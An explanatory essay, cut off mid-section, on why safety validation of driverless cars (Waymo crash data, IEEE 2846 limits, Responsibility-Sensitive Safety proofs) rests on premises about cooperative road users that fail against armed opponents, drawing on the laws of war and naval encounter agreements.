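# Why road-traffic validation of automated vehicles does not carry over to armed opponents

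## How is an automated vehicle shown to be safe among road users it does not control?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver, within stated conditions. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry passengers through several American cities with nobody behind the wheel. SAE International, an engineering association, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system does all the driving without human supervision as long as certain conditions hold. The Level 2 systems that ordinary car buyers can order require a human driver to stay alert and ready to take over.

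Armed forces are interested in ground vehicles that drive themselves, and some of those vehicles would have to move among people who want to stop or destroy them. Road engineers have spent more than a decade working out how to show that a driverless vehicle is safe. Whether an army can use their methods depends on what the engineers assumed about other road users.

### Validation and the safety case

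Validation means gathering evidence that a system does what is needed, safely, in the conditions where it will be used. Verification only checks the system against its written specification. A vehicle can pass verification and still fail in traffic, because the specification simplifies reality and one of those simplifications may be false. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch treat this gap as the central problem. They describe public traffic as an "open context", in which infinitely many interactions are possible and new ones appear after the vehicle has gone into service. They conclude that no system operating in such a context will ever be perfectly valid, and that developers should aim for one that bears no unreasonable risk. They also warn that any statistical argument needs a representative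 sample, which is hard to get when traffic keeps changing.

Developers narrow the task by defining an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which a system is designed. The domain can shrink after release. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended driverless freeway trips by Waymo, a robotaxi company, after its vehicles repeatedly entered restricted areas. One vehicle had driven into a construction zone. Such limits control where and when the vehicle drives but not whom it meets, so the developer still has to make assumptions about those people.

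A safety case combines the evidence and stated assumptions in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Waymo writes one before it releases a version of its software, and uses later crash figures to check the method.

International rules now include safety cases. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation on automated driving systems (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), mainly requires manufacturers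 to run a safety management system, to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, to document a safety case, and to monitor and report on vehicles in use.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the January draft, notes that the draft contains no single bright-line measure of performance. In March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. That is a sensible choice for an open context, where any fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, but it makes a manufacturer's approval depend heavily on the quality of its own argument, including its assumptions about other people.

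### Four kinds of evidence

Most safety cases draw on four kinds of evidence. The most intuitive is the crash rate over many miles of driving, which a company compares with the rate for human drivers.

Engineers can also test a vehicle against a catalogue of scenarios. They describe common situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, set a physically possible range for every speed, distance and braking rate in each, and pick test cases from within those ranges. This lets them examine dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur on the road, but the catalogue includes only situations that somebody thought of or recorded.

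Simulation makes it easy to run the catalogue many thousands of times, but somebody has to program the other road users. Their behaviour may replay recorded traffic or come from a model of how drivers respond, and the results are only about as reliable as that model. The UN drafters saw this problem, and the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs lists includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible.

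Formal safety models replace testing with proof. Their designers assume limits on what other road users will do, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, and derive what the automated vehicle must do to avoid causing a crash. The standard example is a formula for the safe following distance. The proof covers every case within the assumed limits but none outside them.

Each method has weaknesses that the others partly cover. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) review earlier work and report that developers usually need to combine two or more approaches to reach a given level of assurance.

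### What the mileage record contains

Waymo has published the largest record, which covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, the company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had (about three instead of about 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

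Waymo did this analysis itself, using the method from an earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Its crash data come from reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of them are not reported to the police. It does not make this correction for serious injuries, and the omission, if anything, makes human drivers look safer.

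An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, also found fewer crashes, but by a smaller margin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents the results. The researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places. They had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

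The reductions vary by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo counts 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404. It counts 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against a predicted 169, and these are now its largest group. The institute's paper, *Rise of the machines*, helps explain why. Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often. Even a vehicle careful enough to almost never hit others still depends a good deal on them to avoid being hit.

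All of these rates are averages over an encounter distribution, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in use. For example, Waymo's cities see hardly any snow, so its record and the benchmark provide little evidence about driving in snow. A separate statistical literature covers how many miles a developer needs before a low crash rate is meaningful.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

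Scenario catalogues, simulations and formal models all need assumptions about what other people might do. Human drivers make such assumptions without thinking. Few leave enough room for the car ahead to stop as hard as physically possible, and few expect a pedestrian on the pavement to leap sideways into the road. A vehicle that allowed for the worst case at every moment would very rarely hit anything, but it would make little progress in a busy street.

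Engineers express this intuition as reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which is what developers may expect other road users to do, stated as limits such as a maximum braking rate. The main standard for it is IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022 by IEEE, a professional body for engineers that issues technical standards. In a presentation from just before publication, IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition excludes behaviour that is physically possible but hardly ever happens.

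Developers who follow the standard must consider a minimum set of assumptions for each of several common situations. The working group reached these by describing the situation, listing the quantities that govern how each road user moves, and keeping those that could bring the road user closer to the automated vehicle. The January 2022 presentation has seven situations, with limits such as these:

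| Situation | Limits assumed for the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving alongside someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving between a leader and a follower | For the follower: highest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
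| Oncoming traffic | Highest acceleration, weakest braking, widest drift within the lane |
| Intersection, everyone visible | Hardest and weakest braking, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| Intersection, someone hidden | Hardest braking, highest forward and sideways acceleration, fastest change of direction |

Most entries set an upper limit on how sudden or fast a movement can be. "Weakest braking" sets a lower limit. It assumes that the driver behind will notice within a certain time and then brake at least this hard, which is an assumption about what the driver is trying to do as well as about the car.

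The presentation gives the limits as symbols, without numerical values. At the time, the working group knew of only two such values in regulation. The UN rules for automated lane keeping treated any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let developers assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², roughly the hardest a good car can brake on a dry road.

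A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing the values. Developers first identify the relevant situations, operational design domains and road users. They then decide which assumptions apply and update them as the situation changes. Finally, they run the safety model with the chosen values and compare its output with their performance objectives. IEEE (2025) describes this step as validating the selection of assumptions. The working group has also completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025. Its scope, as stated on IEEE's *WG* page, is nearly the same as the original's. Like the original, the amendment excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios.

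Certad and colleagues, for example, chose values from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The video showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their program treated each car in turn as the automated vehicle, searched for four of the standard's situations around it, and recorded how the other road users moved. They set the limit in each category at the largest value recorded. The limit was 2.01 m/s² for a car braking ahead, based on 328 cases, and 2.46 m/s² for a cyclist ahead, based on 132 cases. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the top speed was 8.24 m/s, a sprinting pace.

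The method is transparent and anyone with the recording can repeat it, but it is fragile. Only three cases had a pedestrian walking ahead of a car, and the authors concede that the limit drawn from them may not be representative. A longer recording could only raise each maximum. The braking limit for cars is a fifth of the German figure. From 50 km/h, a car braking steadily at 2.01 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop, and one braking at 10 m/s² needs about 10. A vehicle designed around the gentler figure would be following far too closely if the car ahead braked hard, which never happened in the three quiet weekday hours recorded on a campus. The authors offer their values as a starting point for testing, which seems the right use for them.

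### Accidents on one side, attacks on the other

The car industry handles deliberate harm under separate standards from accidents. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misreads a wet road. Its scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. An earlier edition, now withdrawn, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), classed intentionally altering how the system operates as "feature abuse", which it excluded from its scope.

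ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity engineering standard, covers attacks on a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It does not cover a person who boxes the vehicle in with two trucks, or drives at it to make it swerve, because that person has not hacked or altered the system. They are only another road user, acting in a way that the limits on foreseeable behaviour would exclude as too rare. This division between the standards works on public roads because such people are rare there.

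### The premises

The four kinds of evidence rest on four assumptions about other people. Written out as premises, they are:

1. *Other road users share the traffic rules.* They may break them, and IEEE's working group lists allowance for human violations among the attributes of a good safety model, but both sides know who ought to give way. Formal safety models depend on this most, since they separate the party that creates a danger from the party that must respond to it. Scenario catalogues depend on it too, because traffic law defines many of the situations in them.

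2. *Other road users want to avoid a crash.* This is what justifies a floor under the following driver's braking, and it is built into most simulated drivers, who slow down or steer away. It also supports the safe stop, the fallback in which an automated vehicle halts or pulls over (standards call the result a minimal risk condition). Halting is safe if the people nearby would rather go round.

3. *Other road users behave tomorrow much as they did yesterday.* The mileage record needs this premise. A rate from the last 271 million miles predicts the next million only if the encounter distribution stays roughly the same.

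4. *Developers can observe and record other road users.* Limits taken from drone video need this, and so do scenario catalogues and the models in simulations. Even the comparison with human drivers relies on police reports and mileage counts.

These premises do not have to hold for every road user. Drunk drivers and car thieves also use the roads, and some people obstruct robotaxis for fun. But the premises must hold often enough that exceptions are rare and their rate can be measured, and the exceptions must not cluster around the vehicle's weak points. A drunk driver is dangerous but does not know which situations the software handles badly.

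An armed opponent is a party that uses force, gains from the system's failure, conceals its methods and adapts. This definition is narrower than "hostile person". Someone who stands in front of a robotaxi as a prank violates the second premise for about a minute, but uses no force and probably does not conceal the method.

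## What remains of a safety guarantee when the other side follows no shared rules?

Of the four kinds of evidence, formal safety models depend most on the assumption that other road users follow the same traffic rules. The best-known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

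### How the rules become a theorem

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that decides who pays when one person harms another. Anyone who does something that could hurt others must take reasonable care, and courts work out case by case what is reasonable. Software needs an answer in advance, so RSS gives the duty a fixed mathematical reading, built from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

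1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and never simply take it.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

For any two vehicles, RSS defines a safe distance along the road and another across it. The situation becomes dangerous when both gaps are too small, and each driver must then make a "proper response". On a single lane, the car behind gets a short response time, during which it may speed up a little. After that it must brake at or above a set rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The car in front must not brake harder than a set limit.

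The proof follows one pair of cars, starting at a moment when the gap between them is safe. The cars cannot collide while the gap stays safe. If it becomes unsafe, the follower makes the proper response, and the safe distance includes enough road for that response to succeed, so the follower either regains a safe gap or stops without contact. The same argument applies from the next safe moment, and by induction it covers the whole journey.

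Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to roads with several lanes and conclude that if all cars respond properly at all times, there will be no collisions, an outcome they call "utopia". Other researchers have since checked parts of the mathematics. For example, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the safe distance between cars travelling in the same direction. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a set of safety rules that, if followed, provably prevent collisions.

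*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains RSS as a contract that treats each vehicle as a black box and requires only that it keep to the rules. This makes the proof possible, since nobody could model the inside of every car on the road. But the proof holds only if every vehicle in the situation meets its constraints, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out, and an armed opponent has not agreed to those constraints.

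The worst case in RSS is the worst that a reasonable driver would do, so whoever sets its limits has already estimated what other road users intend. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) claims that worst-case reasoning removes the need for such an estimate, but this is true only while other road users stay within those limits.

### Not to blame, but hit all the same

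No vehicle can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other cars. It cannot prevent the others from hitting it, and a rule against ever getting into that position would amount, the researchers write, to "staying in the parking lot". Their goal is instead that an automated vehicle should never cause a crash and should be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

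In their example, a pedestrian waits on the pavement at a red light while an automated vehicle approaches on green. Under RSS, the vehicle may assume that the pedestrian will stay put and may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the vehicle still has room to stop, it must stop. If the pedestrian steps out later, the vehicle hits them and bears no responsibility.

This trade-off is defensible on public roads. People blamed for a crash can lose money, their licence and sometimes their freedom, so most try to avoid blame, and the crashes that remain are few enough for society to tolerate. These include crashes in which other drivers run into the back of Waymo's cars.

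In combat, blame serves none of these purposes. An opponent who rams a supply truck does not expect to be held liable, and the cargo is lost whether or not the truck responded properly. The army that sent the truck wants to know how often its trucks arrive, and a proof that the truck would not be at fault does not show this. Fault still matters a great deal when a military vehicle hits a civilian or another vehicle in its own convoy. RSS could reasonably govern encounters with civilians and friendly vehicles, as long as the vehicle can tell them from the enemy.

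The fifth rule requires a vehicle to dodge somebody who is breaking the rules, but its formal version is narrower. The automated vehicle has to find a manoeuvre that avoids the crash on the assumption that the offender's acceleration stays constant, except that an offender who is slowing down stays still after stopping. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a "naive prediction". It suits a distracted driver who is drifting out of lane, but not a driver who turns to follow the vehicle as it swerves.

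### One following distance, worked through

The safe following distance is the simplest part of RSS and shows most clearly what happens when somebody exceeds a limit. The formula is:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the follower's speed, v₂ the leader's speed and t the follower's response time. The follower accelerates at a or less during that time, then brakes at b or harder. The leader brakes no harder than B. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake, the third its braking distance, and the last the distance the leader covers before stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

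Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the follower covers 10.25 metres while responding, reaches 21 m/s, and then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The leader stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres.

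If the leader stops at 20 m/s², about twice what a good car's brakes can do, it comes to rest after 10 metres instead of 25. The follower then has 15 metres too little road to stop and hits the leader at about 11 m/s, close to 40 km/h. A vehicle can stop that hard when it drives into an obstacle or takes a disabling hit, and both are common in war. The leader need not even be hostile; it may be the next truck in the same convoy.

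| How the leader stops | Gap the follower needs | Result if the gap is 40.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| At 8 m/s², the assumed limit | 40.4 m | Follower stops just in time |
| At 10 m/s², very hard braking on a dry road | 45.4 m | Impact at about 6 m/s |
| At 20 m/s² | 55.4 m | Impact at about 11 m/s |
| Instantly | 65.4 m | Impact at about 14 m/s |

These impact speeds assume that the follower brakes at exactly 4 m/s². In the 20 m/s² case, a follower that braked at 5.5 m/s² or more would stop in time, and many vehicles can brake that hard on a dry road. But the guarantee assumes only 4 m/s², and a loaded truck on gravel may not be able to brake much harder than that.

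Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the leader brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. The follower cannot inspect the leader's brakes, so it cannot determine the true maximum. The researchers propose that regulators fix the values, much as IEEE 2846 calls for developers to state theirs. A regulator can set these values for every car sold in the country, but not for an enemy's vehicles or for a truck that has just been hit.

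### Physical limits in place of reasonable ones

One answer is to assume only the physical limits of the other vehicle instead of reasonable behaviour by its driver. An enemy driver can ignore the highway code, but tyre grip and engine power still limit the vehicle. In this approach, called reachability analysis, engineers calculate every position the other vehicle could reach within a given time, whatever its driver does, and plan a path that avoids them all.

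The most abrupt thing the car ahead can do, short of reversing, is stop instantly. The last term of the formula then disappears and the required gap grows to 65.4 metres. That distance is enough whether the cause is a careless driver, a hostile one or a roadside bomb, because the calculation does not depend on why the car stopped. An army could build on this part of the guarantee.

The longer gap cuts a lane's capacity by roughly a third. With 5-metre vehicles travelling at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,590 vehicles an hour at the shorter gap and about 1,020 at the longer one. Other drivers would also keep moving into a 65-metre gap, and each time the automated vehicle would have to drop back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the physical limit for this reason, writing that treating every car ahead as if it were standing still "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". The longer gap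 is less of a problem for a convoy on an empty road. The gaps between ten trucks would total about 590 metres instead of 360, and convoys in dangerous country often spread out anyway so that one explosion does not catch two vehicles.

A car alongside is harder to guard against than one ahead. A car in the next lane, 1.5 metres away, can close that gap in one second by swerving at 3 m/s², well within the grip of its tyres. A vehicle that planned for this could hardly let anyone overtake it and could not move at all in a village street. Oncoming traffic is harder still. The RSS formula for two cars approaching head-on adds their stopping distances, which in the example come to about 131 metres if both brake at 4 m/s². Half of that distance is for the other driver to stop in, so if that driver keeps coming, the automated vehicle can stop within its own half and still be hit.

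Much of what keeps a safety margin around a pedestrian small is an assumption about how the pedestrian will behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a vehicle need only stay 50 centimetres away from a pedestrian standing on a residential road. They let the pedestrian accelerate at 2 m/s², compared with an estimated 3.09 m/s² for the sprinter Usain Bolt. The margin is small because they assume the pedestrian accelerates for only half a second and then stops. Somebody who kept accelerating at the same rate would cover 9 metres in three seconds. If the only limits are physical ones on speed and acceleration, the region a person could reach keeps growing, and after a few seconds it covers most of the places where the vehicle might go.

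The method fails against a faster pursuer, because any finite gap eventually closes. If the vehicle drives at 20 m/s and an enemy 65.4 metres behind it drives at 25 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second and is gone after about 13 seconds. A gap ten times as long closes in a little over two minutes. A longer gap gives the vehicle more time, which helps if it can reach a defended position or somebody can stop the pursuer first, but its safety then depends on the defenders rather than the gap.

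RSS does not require a vehicle to get away from one behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring the front vehicle to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. They decided against it because the front vehicle might have to brake for the car ahead at the same time, and the two duties would conflict. Making the follower responsible for the rear lets each vehicle check its neighbours one at a time, but it leaves a vehicle with no instruction for responding to a pursuer.

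An opponent's physical limits are also hard to know. Tyre grip limits how hard any car can accelerate, brake or turn, but an opponent may use machines without tyres, such as small drones, which fly faster than a truck can drive on a rough track. Planning by reachability requires knowing the best performance of every machine the enemy might bring, which the enemy has good reason to hide.

### The rules that war does have

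The laws of war restrict some kinds of deception. Article 37 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. A soldier commits perfidy by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian in order to open fire at close range.

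The same article allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, which mislead the enemy without abusing the protection of the law. Much of what would confuse an automated vehicle is a permitted ruse. The article does not oblige an army to leave road signs and lane markings as its enemy's maps show them. A parked truck that only looks abandoned would also be a ruse.

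The ban on perfidy still gives a vehicle something to rely on. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the ban as an example of a rule that enforces itself, because an army whose soldiers fake surrender soon faces an enemy that no longer accepts surrender. A vehicle might therefore assume that most people with raised hands are giving up. A safety proof needs a firmer limit than "most", however, and soldiers do sometimes break the rule. On a literal reading, Article 37 of Additional Protocol I also bans perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture someone. Posing as a civilian to disable a vehicle with nobody aboard would then not breach it, although other rules may apply.

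The laws of war govern whom a soldier may attack and by what means, but they do not assign right of way between enemy vehicles or set how hard either may brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) draws on the duty drivers owe one another to avoid collisions. Enemy combatants owe each other some duties, such as accepting a surrender, but they have no duty to avoid colliding.

### Lindsay's argument about institutions

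Jon Lindsay, who works on international affairs and technology at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues more broadly that commercial AI depends on shared rules. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he starts from the economic view that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction. Prediction is useful only with good data and clear judgment about which outcomes are worth having. Both depend on institutions, the "rules of the game" by which people solve common problems. In business these include technical standards, enforceable contracts and shared expectations of how others will behave. War tends to break out where such institutions are weak, so the conditions that favour war are the least favourable to AI.

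Robotaxis fit this account well. Their software relies on painted lanes, standard signals, and drivers whom the state has licensed and can punish. The evidence for their safety also depends on institutions, since it draws on police records and mandatory crash reports.

Lindsay tests the claim against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell say make a task suitable for machine learning. War meets few of them. Inputs and outputs are rarely well defined, and goals are vague and contested. The condition that war meets most easily is tolerance for error, but a hostage rescue allows much less error than an ordinary bombardment.

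He also revives a 1980s objection by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated missile shield. Parnas argued that fire-control software has to contain assumptions about the enemy's weapons, which the enemy can change on the day of battle. The result would be "subtle but fatal errors" that no realistic test could reveal beforehand. RSS depends on its braking limits in much the same way.

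In 2023, Lindsay gave ride-hailing as an example of what could not yet be automated, writing that companies still needed a human driver's judgment in crowded streets. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles have made that example out of date. They do not refute his explanation, because Waymo drove them in mapped cities under traffic law, where he would expect automation to succeed. But he argues from theory and history, without measurements, so his argument gives a reason to expect trouble when a road-tested vehicle goes to war but no estimate of how much.

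He accepts that war has some rules. "Anarchy is not absolute," he writes, and even in the world wars enemies coordinated on some things. Geography, shared infrastructure and established practices constrain both sides. He expects military automation to do best where routine is strongest, as in logistics and administration. By that reasoning, a supply truck on a guarded road far behind the front resembles a robotaxi more than it resembles a scout vehicle. How far a safety argument can rely on shared rules depends on which rules enemies have kept, and the best evidence of that comes from the sea.

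### Agreements between navies that might fight

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed one another, with ships bumping and planes passing dangerously close. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. According to the summary kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement commits both navies to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations, avoid manoeuvres where traffic is heavy, and keep a safe distance from ships they are spying on. Horowitz and Scharre add that it set up regular consultation between the two governments.

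The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement is quite close to a set of traffic rules between armed opponents, and two navies preparing to destroy each other accepted it. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, notes that the negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each, and credits the naval staffs, who ran the talks as a practical matter away from political attention. Horowitz and Scharre refer to the agreement's "perceived success" in reducing the risk of accidental escalation, and "perceived" is apt because nobody can know how many collisions it prevented. The rules did not stop Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ships in February 1988, in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement was never tested in open fighting, because the two navies never went to war.

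The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea extended the idea to the western Pacific. More than 20 nations, including China, the United States, Japan and Russia, approved it at a naval symposium in Qingdao in April 2014. A Chinese ship had nearly collided with an American cruiser the year before, according to Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014). In Marshall's *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines* (2014), a Pentagon spokesman said the code provides safety procedures and a basic communication plan.

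The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea is not legally binding, which Parmar (2014) calls its main loophole while conceding that a binding text would probably have failed. In 2012, China had objected even to the word "code" because it sounded like law. A more practical gap, according to *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*, is that the code covers only naval ships and aircraft, while most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels. China and the United States also signed separate agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but Horowitz and Scharre report that incidents between the two countries have continued.

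Horowitz and Scharre also describe a case on land, which may be the most relevant one for a ground vehicle. India and China agreed in 1996 and 2005 on what their troops may do along their disputed Himalayan border. The agreements did not prevent deadly clashes there in 2020, but both sides generally avoided using firearms, as agreed, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down. The rule that survived only limited which weapons the soldiers used, and they still fought at close quarters. A vehicle caught in such a clash would probably not be shot at, but the rule would not protect it from being blocked or pushed off the road.

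### Rules of the road for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar arrangement for machines, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet another country's forces, especially in the air and at sea. Governments could share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. Under two further proposals, militaries would mark their systems to show how autonomous they are and keep autonomous systems out of certain areas.

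The plan's rules concern outward behaviour, which an outsider can check by watching another army's vehicles. Rules about code would be harder to enforce because an outsider cannot inspect that army's software. RSS also sets rules for outward behaviour and treats each car as a black box. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could begin alone by announcing how its systems will behave, much as a driver might announce that they will keep to the right and advise others to do the same. They add that this works only if both sides want to avoid a crash.

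Little has come of the idea so far. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore such an agreement and a workshop held as part of the project. One participant believed that the group had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than anyone had spent in all the time before. CNAS published a longer study of such measures for the Indo-Pacific, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after November 2024, still presents the agreement as one that governments could make.

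Even a signed agreement would cover only part of the problem, since its purpose is to keep countries from stumbling into a war that neither wants. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that rules can break down once war has begun. For centuries, prize law regulated how warships and privateers treated merchant ships, including which ones they could attack and how they had to protect the crews. It broke down in the First World War because submarines could comply only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the advantage of sinking ships without warning was too great. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

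An army could still use an encounter agreement in a safety case for vehicles that patrol a tense border. The armed people they meet there would rather not start a war, so assumptions about their behaviour could rest on the agreed rules and on a record of how well both sides had kept them. The safety case would have to name the events that end those assumptions, such as the first shots, and specify what the vehicles do from then on.

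## What changes when the other party wants the collision?

Horowitz and Scharre's encounter rules work only if both sides want to avoid a crash, and much of road validation depends on the same condition. Drivers who ignore the traffic rules still brake or swerve to save themselves. Engineers rely on this when they write path-planning software, program the other road users in a simulation, and choose what the vehicle does after something goes wrong.

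### Planners that expect others to make room

The simplest planning software predicts where everybody else will go and then looks for a path through the remaining space. In a dense crowd or a busy merge there is often no such path, and the vehicle stops, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Better prediction does not solve it, according to the research reviewed in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018). Even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly would take extreme evasive action, because its plan would not account for people making room for it. It needs a model of how it and the people nearby avoid each other.

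Newer planners predict how other drivers would react to each manoeuvre the vehicle might make. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, warn that such planners implicitly assume others will yield and can therefore become too aggressive. Their planner samples many possible manoeuvres and, for each, several possible reactions from a model trained on recorded driving. It can also make the vehicle edge forward, as human drivers do, to find out whether another driver will let it in. In simulation it drove more safely and efficiently than older kinds of planner.

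An automated vehicle can edge forward to find out whether another driver will yield, because drivers who slow down in response usually mean to yield. An opponent has every reason to slow down without meaning to yield, and a model trained on ordinary traffic would assign that a very low probability.

*Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) explicitly assumes that everyone obeys the traffic regulations whenever physically possible. The paper needs this assumption to rule out a collision when the automated vehicle has right of way, but claims to rule one out whatever others do when the vehicle has to give way. That claim holds for careless drivers, but someone who wants to ram a waiting vehicle can still do it.

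Simulated drivers are also modeled as wanting to avoid a crash. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) gives the driver on the main road a cooperation level between 0, where the driver ignores the merging vehicle, and 1, where the driver watches it and avoids conflict with it. A planner that assumed full cooperation had to brake hard in more than 65% of runs when the driver did not cooperate at all.

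*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) uses a similar scale, from drivers who yield down to drivers who ignore the merging vehicle, at zero. An indifferent driver does not react to the vehicle, so braking in time avoids the crash. A hostile driver would belong below zero, because that driver would change speed to hit the vehicle.

*Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) comes closer. The researchers thought some drivers might turn "combative" towards automated cars known for being cautious. Three seconds into the simulation, they switched a normal driver to an aggressive one. The merging vehicle gave way and braked rapidly to a stop near the end of the merging zone. That is a good response to an aggressive commuter, who only wants to get ahead and will soon be gone.

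### The merge as a game

Suppose an automated vehicle and another car reach a merge at the same time, and each can go or wait. The table gives the payoffs as (vehicle, other).

| Road version | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **Vehicle waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

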